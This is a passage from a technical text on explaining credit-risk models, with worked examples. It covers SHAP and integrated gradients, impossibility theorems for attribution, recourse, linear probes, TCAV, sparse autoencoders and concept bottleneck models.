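The refused applicant has no headroom, so f = −7 + 3.6 + 2.4 + 1 = 0. The baseline applicant has headroom of 0.4, so f = −7 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.6 = −3. The two formulas agree for every other applicant too, because s − h always equals u + d − 1. SHAP therefore gives 1.4, 0.6 and 1.0 for both networks, although one computes strain (how overstretched a borrower is) and the other computes headroom (how much slack the borrower has). Changing these internal values affects the networks differently. Setting strain to zero lowers the refused applicant's log-odds to −2 and leaves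 the baseline applicant's at −3. Setting headroom to zero leaves the refused applicant's at 0 and lowers the baseline applicant's to −4.6.

An attribution can also miss information that the lender would rather the network didn't hold. Suppose the file includes a flag z, which is 1 for postcodes in certain districts, and a network has two extra hidden units that each copy z. The output layer gives one of them a weight of +2 and the other a weight of −2:

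f = −3 + 4s + m + 2z − 2z.

The table assumes that the refused applicant lives in a flagged district and the baseline applicant does not.

| | Original model | Model with the postcode units | After removal of the −2 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's log-odds | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Applicant's default probability | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| SHAP values of u, d and m | 1.4, 0.6, 1.0 | 1.4, 0.6, 1.0 | 1.4, 0.6, 1.0 |
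| SHAP value of z | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Integrated gradients also assigns z an attribution of zero before the removal, because the slopes of +2 and −2 cancel. Conditional SHAP could assign z a nonzero value if flagged districts had higher debt ratios, but that value would be the same for the original model and the one with the postcode units.

Zero is the right attribution for the model as deployed, because changing the flag changes nobody's score. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the flag affected a decision, but not for someone who plans to change the network or reuse part of it. An engineer who prunes the network to make it faster might remove one of the two units. Retraining on new loans might move the weight of −2 to −1.8, which would add 0.2 to the log-odds of everyone in a flagged district and raise their odds of default by 22%. A colleague might build a pricing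 model on the hidden layer's outputs, and that model would receive the flag as an unlabelled number. New attributions would reveal the flag's effect on the pruned or retrained network, but only after the change. Exact cancellation is contrived, and only experiments on internal representations can show whether a real model holds information that it suppresses.

Some attribution methods do depend on how a network computes its output. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the output score back through the network one layer at a time, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that they don't satisfy implementation invariance, whereas SHAP does. Both replace gradients with differences between the case and a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that the chain rule makes gradients independent of the intermediate steps but doesn't hold for these differences.

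Path-dependent TreeSHAP is another exception, because its values depend on the tree's structure. The tree in the TreeSHAP example split on utilisation first, and its path-dependent values were 0.54 for utilisation and 0.42 for the debt ratio. A tree that splits on the debt ratio first can give the same output for every applicant. With the same 1,000 past applicants, its values are 0.25 for utilisation and 0.71 for the debt ratio, so the main reason changes although the function and the data are the same. This dependence doesn't help anyone find a concept, because it reflects only the order of the splits.

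### Shares and effects

Shapley's rule divides a total among players, and a player's share can differ from how much the total would fall without that player. Suppose Anna and Ben share a taxi for 20 euros. Alone, Anna would have paid 12 and Ben 16. Anna's Shapley share is 8, the average of the 12 she would pay alone and the 4 she adds to Ben's fare, but if she walks, the fare falls by only 4.

In the credit model, resetting the refused applicant's utilisation to 0.3 lowers his log-odds by 2.0, which is more than utilisation's SHAP value of 1.4. The SHAP value averages utilisation's effects at a low and a high debt ratio, but the applicant already has the high debt ratio, and the two features reinforce each other. The table compares the model's response with the prediction made by subtracting the SHAP value from his score.

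| Feature reset to baseline | SHAP value | Actual fall in log-odds | Default probability predicted from SHAP | Model's default probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 1.4 | 2.0 | 19.8% | 11.9% |
| Debt ratio | 0.6 | 1.2 | 35.4% | 23.1% |
| Missed payments | 1.0 | 1.0 | 26.9% | 26.9% |

With a cut-off of 15%, a clerk who subtracted 1.4 would tell the applicant that paying down his card would not be enough, but the model would accept him. Subtraction gives the right prediction only for missed payments, which the formula adds separately from everything else.

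A SHAP value of zero can also mislead, because changing that input may still change the decision. Suppose a fraud check raises an alert if exactly one of two records, the credit file and the bank account, shows a new address. An applicant with a new address in both records raises no alert, and a baseline applicant with no new address raises none either. As the records are switched from the baseline's values to the applicant's, the first switch adds 1 to the alert score and the second subtracts 1. SHAP averages over both orders, so each record gets a value of zero, even though changing either one back to its baseline value would trigger the alert.

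The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* warns against reading the values as effects. A positive value, for example, doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction. The chapter recommends showing Shapley values next to an individual conditional expectation plot, which graphs the model's output for one case as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. For the refused applicant, the plot for utilisation would show the bend at 0.4, below which paying down the card doesn't help him further. The plot doesn't show what would happen if he also reduced his other debts, and finding that out takes more runs of the model.

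### An impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that no complete and linear rule for dividing the gap can reliably predict the effect of a change. Completeness again means that the attributions add up to the whole gap in output, and linearity is another name for Shapley's additivity axiom. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

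An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose three lenders each use a different piecewise linear function to calculate how much utilisation contributes to the log-odds.

| Curve | Contribution at u = 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | Attribution at 0.9 | Effect of going from 0.9 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Flat at the top | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
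| Peaked | 0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | +0.3 |

With a baseline of 0.3, the attribution must be 1.8 for every curve because of completeness. But the same small cut in utilisation lowers the risk under one curve, raises it under another and does nothing under the third. Because of linearity, the same problem arises with more features. In a model that adds up one curve per feature, SHAP and integrated gradients assign each feature the rise in its own curve, which doesn't determine how a small change in that feature affects the output.

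If the explanation uses a background set of past applicants as its baseline, the attribution is the curve's height at the applicant minus its average height over that set. Someone can still bend the curve near the applicant and adjust it elsewhere to restore the average. The theorem therefore assumes that some of the background set lies far enough from the applicant to allow this adjustment, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include the bent curves. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption.

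Any inference from the attribution to the effect of the cut must give the same answer for all three curves. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if a rule based on attributions detects some behaviour with at least 90% probability in every model that has it, there is a model without that behaviour for which the rule also reports it with at least 90% probability. In the worst case, the rule is no better than random guessing. The theorem applies to questions about a model's behaviour near a given case, including whether changing a feature would improve the output and whether the model ignores a feature that ought to be irrelevant, such as a branch code.

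*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* gives SHAP and integrated gradients as examples of methods that can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that analysts define exactly what they want to know, then run the model on suitably changed cases. This can work better than more complicated attribution methods. For the three curves, running the model once at a utilisation of 0.8 gives the answer.

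The direct approach needs more runs as the number of features grows. Trying every combination of five values for each of ten features takes almost 10 million runs, so an analyst would have to sample. If none of 1,000 random applications within the applicant's reach passes the cut-off, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all such applications would pass, but a rare combination still could.

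The theorem doesn't show that attributions divide the gap incorrectly, or that they mislead for every model. Linear models are an exception, because dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the slope, but additive models in general are not, because each of the three curves could belong to one. The developer of an additive model such as an explainable boosting machine can, however, print the curves, and a validator can read the effect of a change from them. A lender can also require risk never to fall as utilisation rises. That rules out the peaked curve but not the flat one, so the attribution still wouldn't show whether a small cut in utilisation helps.

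LIME and plain slopes are not complete, so this theorem doesn't cover them. For the three curves, the slopes just below 0.9 are 3, 0 and −3, which correctly predict the effect of the cut. Slopes have a different weakness, which Günther, Szabados and colleagues analyse together with SHAP in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). They start with every function the model could be, given what the auditor already knows, and keep those that match the observed output. They then keep only those that also match the explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step leaves a less complex set, measuring complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

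A slope is informative by this standard if the auditor knows that the model's slopes are bounded and change gradually. Knowing only that the model is differentiable is not enough, because the model could behave in any way a short distance from the case. SHAP values take in much more of the input space, and they are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. Ten SHAP values give only ten equations for the 1,023 average outputs used to calculate them, one for each non-empty coalition of features. In additive models whose curves are deep trees, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly but is still uninformative, because one point on a curve may reveal nothing about the rest of it.

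Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single decisions are meaningless unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or for the explanation's stability around the case. Their proofs support this for an auditor who knows nothing else about the model. But a lender's validator usually knows how deep the trees are and any restrictions on the curves. The results for trees don't settle the case that matters most in credit, a boosted sum of hundreds of shallow trees. Even an explanation that doesn't narrow down the rest of the function can correctly record how a score differs from a baseline.

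Correlated features create another limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose a file contains two identical utilisation figures, and one model uses only the first while another uses only the second. A faithful ranking puts a different figure on top for each model, so a single ranking for both must leave the two figures unordered.

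### Recourse and robustness

Loan applicants want to know which change would get them a better result, and lenders want to give similar applicants similar explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models no attribution method can do both. The paper assumes that a person can change their features only by a limited distance and needs the output to improve by at least a set amount. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that achieves this improvement whenever one exists within that distance. It is robust if its attributions vary continuously with the features.

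The proof idea works even for f(x) = x². Suppose someone wants to raise the output by 2 and can move x by at most 2. Only moving left is enough when x is below −0.5, and only moving right is enough when x is above 0.5, so the attribution must be negative in the first range and positive in the second. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though either would work.

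A lender could run into this conflict if it accepted unsecured loans up to 5,000 euros and secured loans from 20,000 euros, with nothing in between. Advice based on the nearest acceptable amount would have to tell someone who asks for 12,400 euros to ask for less and someone who asks for 12,600 to ask for more. Fokkema and colleagues expect similar conflicts in most models more complicated than a linear one, including decision trees and neural networks. If they had to choose, they would give up robustness before recourse.

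They also tested existing methods on an automatic check that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages slopes over slightly altered inputs) all gave flat attributions that pointed to no useful change, although darkening the background would have got the picture accepted. Because this example was constructed, it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

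The conflict disappears if every application between two acceptable ones is also acceptable. The direction to the nearest acceptable application then satisfies both requirements. The credit model meets this condition, but SHAP doesn't give that direction. If the missed payment can't be changed, the nearest acceptable application lowers utilisation and the debt ratio by equal amounts, while SHAP assigns utilisation more than twice the value it assigns the debt ratio.

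Fokkema and colleagues suggest getting around the theorem by either listing all the directions that work or using more abstract features in which the model is linear. Repayment strain is such a feature, because f = −3 + 4s + m is linear in s and m. But someone has to find the abstract feature first, and the applicant has to know how to reduce it.

### The case for attributions

Supporters of SHAP can accept all these results, because many explanations don't have to predict the effect of a change. A customer who pays a premium of 442 when the base is 400 may only want to know what makes up the difference. Shapley designed his rule for such questions of fair division. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients corresponds to a related rule, the Aumann–Shapley method, which economists use to share a project's cost among participants according to their demands. *Shapley Values*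 lists the analyst's freedom to choose the comparison, such as the average customer, a subgroup or a single person, as a strength.

Attributions also help developers find errors. *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (Molnar, 2023) lists debugging first among the reasons to interpret a model. LIME exposed the religion classifier's reliance on message headers without any theory of what the classifier computed. Exact interventional SHAP values are zero for every feature that a model doesn't use, so a nonzero value for a branch code proves that the model responds to it. A zero value doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, as the two address records showed. To rule out a feature, a developer should look at many cases and change the feature directly.

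SHAP gives the debt ratio a misleading value of 0.6 because it splits the joint effect of the debt ratio and utilisation equally between them. An analyst can instead report that effect separately, which *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* mentions as an alternative to averaging over orders. Measured from the original baseline, utilisation alone adds 0.8, the debt ratio alone adds nothing, missed payments add 1.0, and utilisation and the debt ratio together add a further 1.2. These figures show that the debt ratio matters only in combination with utilisation, which is a useful clue to strain.

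But this clue depends on the baseline. The joint effect is zero when the baseline is the accepted applicant with a utilisation of 0.8, although the model computes strain in the same way. The number of feature pairs also grows from 45 for 10 features to 3,741 for 87.

Analysts can also avoid the split by grouping features, as *Shapley Values* suggests for correlated ones. In the credit model, utilisation and the debt ratio form a natural group with a value of 2.0, which equals strain's whole contribution and the amount the log-odds would fall if the applicant reset both features. But the analyst has to know in advance that the two belong together, and the group would get the same 2.0 whether the network computed strain or headroom.

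## Finding concepts inside a trained model

To find out whether a network computes strain or headroom, an analyst has to look at its internal representation. If the analyst has cases in which a concept is clearly present, they can use them to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept in the representation. If they don't know which concepts to look for, they can use a sparse autoencoder to find candidates.

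### What is possible for tree models

Boosted trees have no hidden layer to search. The closest thing is the list of each tree's output, which is 500 numbers per applicant for an ensemble of 500 trees. A developer could train a probe to estimate repayment strain from that list. But the model only adds these numbers to get the score, so the list contains no intermediate step.

The simplest alternative is to group features and test the group by changing inputs. If the trees have approximated strain, an applicant with u = 0.7 and d = 0.8 should score about the same as the refused applicant, who has u = 0.9 and d = 0.6. This test is faithful because it runs the lender's own model, but it can only confirm or reject a concept the analyst has already thought of.

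A developer can also train a neural network to reproduce the trees' scores and look for concepts in that network. The scores won't match exactly. If the network's log-odds are within 0.3 of the trees', an applicant at 10% under the trees could be between 7.6% and 13.0% under the network, which matters if the cut-off is 10%. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the trees contain the network's concepts, since the strain and headroom networks also give identical scores. The network is best treated as a source of ideas. If it contains something like strain, the developer can test that idea on the trees with the pair of applicants above.

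### Training a probe

Suppose a language model estimates default risk from applicants' letters, and a validator wants to know whether it represents falling income. The validator collects 200 letters that describe a fall in income and 200 that don't, runs the model on each letter and records the numbers in one layer. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that a letter describes falling income:

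p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b))),

where a is the list of numbers for the letter, w is a list of fitted weights and b is a constant. Scaled to length 1, w is the concept direction. The further a letter's representation lies along it, the more confident the probe is that income has fallen.

Accuracy on the 400 training letters means little. If the layer has 1,000 numbers, a linear probe can separate 400 letters almost however someone labels them. The validator therefore needs new letters, and some controls:

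- Arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) give each word a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. A probe that does nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones says little about the network.
- Raw inputs. If a classifier that sees only word counts does just as well, the concept is plain from the text, and the network may have done no work to represent it.
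- A different source. The falling-income letters may all have come from one branch's hardship form, in which case the probe may have learned to recognise the form.

A probe that passes all of these tests still shows only that the concept can be read from the layer. The rest of the network may not use the concept. The table shows the difference between a concept being readable and being used for the strain network, the headroom network and the network with two postcode units, assuming that each hidden layer contains only the quantities listed.

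| Hidden layer | Concept | Can a linear probe read it? | Change in log-odds if the concept rises by 1 inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, m | Strain | Yes | +4 |
| s, m | Headroom | No | Not applicable |
| u, d, m, h | Headroom | Yes | +4 |
| u, d, m, h | Strain | Yes, as u + d − 1 + h | +4 |
| s, m, z, z | Postcode flag | Yes | 0 |

In the strain network, two applicants with u + d of 0.6 and 0.9 both have zero strain. If they also have the same number of missed payments, their hidden-layer activations are identical, so no probe can distinguish headroom of 0.4 from headroom of 0.1. Headroom is a sensible concept to people, but it has no direction in this network. We can therefore tell the two networks apart with a probe for headroom, which we could not do with SHAP. A probe for strain would not distinguish them because it succeeds on both, even though no unit in the headroom network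 computes strain. A probe can also read the postcode flag without error, although the flag has no effect on the score.

### From a direction to a sensitivity

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to measure how much a network's output responds to a concept. Their method is called TCAV, for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. It starts with a probe that separates examples of the concept from random examples, and takes the probe's direction, v. It then calculates the slope of the output along that direction:

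S = ∇f(a) · v,

where f(a) is the output as a function of the layer's numbers a, and ∇f(a) is the list of its slopes with respect to those numbers.

In the strain network, the hidden layer is (s, m) and f = −3 + 4s + m, so the slopes are (4, 1). Suppose an analyst collects applicants who are overstretched but still pay on time, and the probe returns the direction (0.8, −0.6), toward more strain and fewer missed payments. The sensitivity is 4 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.6) = 2.6. Moving the representation 0.1 along this direction would add 0.26 to the log-odds, because the extra strain outweighs the better payment record.

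The baseline applicant also has a sensitivity of 2.6, although no small change in her application would create any strain. The sensitivity measures how the network responds to a change in its hidden layer, and there may be no similar application that produces that change.

Kim and colleagues describe a whole class of cases, such as all refused applicants, by the share with a positive sensitivity. This share is the TCAV score, so if 83 of 100 refused applicants have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.83. The score does not depend on the size of the sensitivity. In the strain network the slopes are the same for everyone, so the directions (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.2, 0.98) both score 1, although the second has a sensitivity of only 0.18. Kim and colleagues note that an analyst could use a measure that takes size into account.

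A direction learned from meaningless examples also produces a score. In the strain network, half of all random directions would score 1 and the other half 0, so a single high score could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random examples each time. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5.

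This test screens out noise, but it is easy to pass. With 500 runs, an average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would pass (t = 4.5). Every run uses the same concept examples, so a quirk they share, such as the hardship form, would pass as consistently as the concept itself. Sorting new cases by their position along the direction can expose such quirks. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests the direction reflected suits or ties.

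"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also reports a test of TCAV in which the right answer was roughly known. Four networks were trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and the captions matched the pictures at a different rate for each network. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how far it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores followed this accuracy closely for cabs and cucumbers, the two classes reported. Fifty people then looked at maps of important pixels, made with integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The comparison somewhat favours TCAV, because the maps were tested by how well people interpreted them, while the TCAV scores were compared directly with the networks' accuracy.

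TCAV helped to explain why a network that grades diabetic eye disease often classed mild cases as moderate. It showed that the network's "mild" output was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. An insurer could use the method on a network that overprices one group of policies. But the published evidence comes from images, in which people can usually agree whether a concept such as stripes is present. Two loan officers may disagree about which letters describe financial strain, and the direction would then depend on who chose the examples.

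### Probing a network built for tables

TabPFN is a neural network for tabular data, the kind most credit models use. Its developers trained it on many synthetic tables. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes and a new case, it predicts the new outcome without further training. Unlike boosted trees, it has layers that researchers can search for concepts.

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, ran the TabPFN network on data from formulas such as y = x₁x₂ + x₃ and trained linear probes on each layer. The probes recovered the product x₁x₂ easily in the middle layers but less well towards the end. They recovered the answer y from layer 5 onwards, while the network's own output step, when applied to earlier layers, gave the right answer only from about layer 8. The researchers conclude that TabPFN calculates the product first and then adds x₃.

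The probes don't establish that order. Since x₁x₂ = y − x₃, a linear probe can compute x₁x₂ by subtracting x₃ from y at any layer that contains both. The researchers' other probes could read y and the inputs from about layer 5. The model may compute the product as an intermediate step, or the probe may only be deriving it from y. In the same way, a probe could recover strain from any layer that contains the credit score and the number of missed payments.

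When the researchers pooled representations from separate tables, each generated with different coefficients, probes could not recover the coefficients. Probes succeeded only when all the data were in one large table with an extra column that identified the coefficients, and the researchers suspect that the probe was then detecting which data it had been given. If TabPFN encodes the same quantity differently for each table, a concept direction that a validator documents this quarter may be useless once the lender updates its table of past loans.

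Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, removed attention heads from a newer version, TabPFN-2.5, to see which ones affected its predictions. These heads combine information from different features. In the first layer, two heads were about equally selective in what they attended to. Removing one of them changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, roughly five times as much as removing any other head in any layer. Removing the other had almost no effect. A validator who looked only at selectivity would have thought both important. The evidence comes from two synthetic datasets, and on the second one the head with the largest effect was in layer 16.

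Some researchers have looked for concepts in single units. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) ran TabPFN on hospital emergency records and compared 2,304 units with groups of diagnosis codes. The paper defines selectivity as the share of a unit's total association score that belongs to one concept, so a unit associated with only one concept would score 1. Most units were neither strongly associated with a diagnosis nor selective. The best unit-diagnosis pair was statistically significant in two of four prediction tasks, and no selectivity exceeded 0.73.

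Even the clearest match, between a unit and congenital malformations, is hard to name, because the features most closely related to the unit's activity were recent intensive-care admissions, heart rate and hypothyroidism. "Seriously ill before" might describe the unit as well as the diagnosis does. A lender that matched units to a list of concepts such as "overstretched" and "recently divorced" would face the same problem, because the best match on the list may not describe the unit well.

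### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are often hard to name because a network may represent more concepts than it has units. It can do this by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others, a hypothesis known as superposition. One unit then responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting a layer's numbers as a few active units chosen from a much larger set. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe the usual form, which in the notation used here is

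q = max(0, W_enc a + b) and a′ = W_dec q.

The encoder turns the layer's numbers, a, into the activations q of the new units, and the decoder turns q back into a reconstruction, a′. Each column of W_dec is one unit's direction in the original layer. Training minimises

L = ‖a − a′‖² + α Σ q_j.

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises total activation, so a larger α leaves fewer units active. Some versions keep only the k largest activations instead of using the second penalty. An ordinary autoencoder compresses the layer into fewer numbers, but *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) points out that a smaller representation isn't interpretable unless it is also sparse.

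To see how the penalty works, suppose a layer has two numbers and the autoencoder has three units, with the directions (1, 0) for heavy borrowing, (0, 1) for late payment and (0.6, 0.8) for falling income. A letter produces the activation (0.6, 0.8) in the layer. The autoencoder can reconstruct it perfectly from falling income alone, with an activation of 1, or from heavy borrowing at 0.6 and late payment at 0.8. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 for the first description and 0.14 for the second, so training favours the first.

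But a letter about heavy borrowing and late payments, with no fall in income, could produce the same activation. The autoencoder would indicate falling income even though its reconstruction was perfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls such ambiguities unavoidable. Changing the penalty, number of units or random seed can also produce a different set of concepts for the same network. A validator should therefore at least train the autoencoder twice and check which units appear both times.

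The reconstruction is also a weak test because an autoencoder can reproduce most of a layer but lose the small part that determines the loan decision. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) tests this more directly by feeding the reconstruction into the rest of the network in place of the original numbers. If the strain network's autoencoder reproduced the refused applicant's strain correctly but dropped the missed payment, his default probability would fall from 50% to 26.9%. An explanation based on the autoencoder's units would then omit one of the reasons for the refusal.

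### Naming the units and testing the names

The units come without names, so researchers usually name a unit by collecting the texts that activate it most and having a language model describe what those texts share. Tatsat and Shater also raise one unit's activation while the model completes a sentence about the meaning of the word "X", and use the completion as the name. With this second method, they labelled unit 471 of a 16,384-unit autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2B model as credit or financial risk.

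A name based on a unit's strongest examples can be badly incomplete. Suppose a unit is active on 40 of 1,000 letters, and is named "falling income" because 30 of those 40 describe falling income. If 120 of the 1,000 letters describe falling income, the unit misses three quarters of them. To test a name, the validator should use it to predict which new letters will activate the unit, and include letters that fit the name but share no wording with the original examples.

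Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found several units with inaccurate names. One identified Italian places with an area under the ROC curve of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. It had learned the English phrase rather than the concept, so it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A lender relying on such a unit could miss a concept in letters written in another language.

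A third unit distinguished AI-written text from human-written text with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. A unit that predicts default might likewise respond to the layout of one broker's letters.

A unit can also fail to activate on some examples of its concept because another unit covers them. Chanin and colleagues (2024) call one form of this absorption. For example, a unit for missed payments might not activate on letters about missed mortgage payments because a more specific unit already does, and the penalty is lower for one active unit than for two. The general unit's name would be right for every letter that activates it, but counting its activations would understate how often missed payments come up.

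Testing so many units also produces false discoveries. If none of 16,384 units is linked to default, testing each at the 5% level will still flag about 819 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes limiting these errors with knockoffs, artificial copies of the units that keep the correlations between them but have no link to the outcome. A unit counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its own copy.

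### Credit risk and bias in a language model

Tatsat and Shater, who work at Barclays, believe theirs was the first use of these methods in finance. Besides unit 471, they found units labelled as banking terms, risk assessment and financial risk in payments. They also tried to detect biased language in loan files. They wrote sentences showing bias about gender, marital status and ethnicity, selected the units that responded strongly, and calculated those units' share of all activation in a new text, which they call the bias ratio.

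A note that called an applicant high-risk because she was "a single mother with irregular income" had a ratio of 0.41. Two other biased notes scored 0.36 and 0.40, and two neutral notes scored 0.25 and 0.28. The biased notes all scored higher than the neutral ones, but five invented sentences can't show how often the method would raise false alarms, and a quarter of the activation in one neutral note came from units that were supposed to indicate bias. The ratio also describes only the text, so it would be high for a note that quotes a biased remark to reject it, and it doesn't show that the bias changed a lending decision.

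### Comparison with simpler probes

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computing, so they should do something a plain probe can't. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether they do on 113 yes/no classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They trained one set of probes on autoencoder units and another directly on the model's layer, using logistic regression, boosted trees and three other standard methods. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. They did this both with and without the autoencoder probes among the candidates.

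Adding autoencoder probes made the results slightly worse on average. They also did not help when training data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, although the researchers expected meaningful units to be most useful in those conditions. In a direct comparison, autoencoder probes performed best on 2.2% of datasets.

An earlier study by Anthropic researchers had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked into why. Their own probes had used only the last token's representation. When they let the autoencoder probes use every token, the win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell back to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use every token too. Much of the apparent advantage had therefore come from limiting the ordinary probes to the last token.

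Heap and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but different words still produce different numbers in its layers, so an autoencoder can find units that respond to particular words. A unit's sensible name is therefore no evidence that the network learned the concept in training. Validators can apply the randomisation test for attributions here too, by training a second autoencoder on a copy of the network with random weights and setting aside the kinds of unit that appear in both autoencoders.

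The 113 tasks all came with labels, and a developer who has labels can simply train a probe. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the autoencoder's real use is to find concepts that nobody has thought to label, which is a good reply to part of the criticism. Kantamneni and colleagues made a discovery of this kind with a unit that seemed to mark ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. When its output conflicted with the dataset's labels, the labels were often wrong. Votes by three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from 25% of the labels. The unit prompted the researchers to check the labels, though they later found that logistic regression could reveal the same errors.

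Kantamneni and colleagues also say that their study is one data point and doesn't settle the value of the whole approach. It does suggest that a lender could start by using an autoencoder to find a candidate concept, such as borrowers who support a relative. Staff would then label some letters for that concept, and a developer would train an ordinary probe with the usual controls, so the final evidence wouldn't depend on the autoencoder.

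### Concepts missing from the list

A list of human concepts can be wrong even if a probe can detect each of them. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study hidden concepts that contradict the expected relation between two known ones. Suppose a lender expects heavy card use and large savings to be opposites. Small-business owners may have more of both, since they keep cash for bills and put purchases on cards. If the network represents business ownership but the lender's list omits it, the relation between card use and savings will seem inconsistent.

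Parisini and colleagues look for frustration by comparing the directions of the known concepts with those of a sparse autoencoder's units. A unit frustrates a pair of concepts if the similarity between the two concepts has the opposite sign to the product of the unit's similarities to each. In the example, the pair's similarity is negative and the product is positive. They weight each direction by its effect on predictions near the decision boundary. Without this weighting, the measure did not reliably detect frustration.

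In 600 simulated datasets, a model restricted to the known concepts was less accurate when a hidden concept contradicted them than when it reinforced them, while an unrestricted network was about equally accurate in both cases. The researchers then used two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in news headlines and telling gulls from terns. In both, adding the missing concept to the model reduced the measured frustration (p = 0.0488). That p-value is just below the usual threshold, and it overstates the evidence because it comes from ten overlapping splits of the same data. The researchers had also chosen the hidden concept in advance because they knew it conflicted with the other two. A lender would need the method to point to a concept nobody had suspected, which neither experiment tested.

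## Building a model that decides through named concepts

Probes and autoencoders search for concepts in a network that nobody trained to represent them. With a concept bottleneck model, the developer chooses the concepts first, then trains a network to estimate each one and to decide from those estimates alone. A validator does not have to search for a concept such as repayment strain, because one unit is meant to represent it, but will find it harder to establish that the unit represents nothing else.

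### From features to concepts to a decision

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes such a model as two functions in sequence, written here as r(g(x)). The first, g, estimates each concept from the features x, and the second, r, computes the output from those estimates. The training data need a label for every concept as well as for the outcome, but new cases need no labels. A developer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and penalising the gap between each unit's value and the concept's label.

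In the credit model, the concepts could be strain and missed payments, with r = −3 + 4s + m. A lender that knows u and d doesn't need a network to compute strain, because it can add a column for max(0, u + d − 1). Koh and colleagues distinguish such feature engineering, which uses handwritten functions, from a bottleneck, which learns each concept from labelled examples. Suppose instead that the lender has no reliable debt ratio and has to estimate strain from a year of bank transactions, with loan officers' assessments as the labels.

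Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models on two image tasks. In grading arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, the models' typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 on a four-level scale, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. In identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes, they misclassified 20% to 24% of images, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The bottleneck models also estimated the concepts more accurately than probes on the ordinary network did. On the bird task, their concept error was about 3%, compared with about 9% for the probes.

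The x-ray result may not carry over to credit. Radiologists use those same concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so the list is nearly complete by definition. A default is an event rather than a grade assigned from concepts, so any list of concepts may omit something in the borrower's file that helps predict it.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compare three training methods:

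- Independent: train g to match the concept labels, and train r to predict the outcome from the true labels.
- Sequential: train g first, then train r on g's estimates.
- Joint: train both at once by minimising Σ [ L_Y(r(g(x)), y) + λ Σ L_C(g_j(x), c_j) ].

L_Y is the error in predicting the outcome y, and L_C is the error in estimating concept c_j. The weight λ sets how much the concept error counts in training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large, the result approaches that of sequential training.

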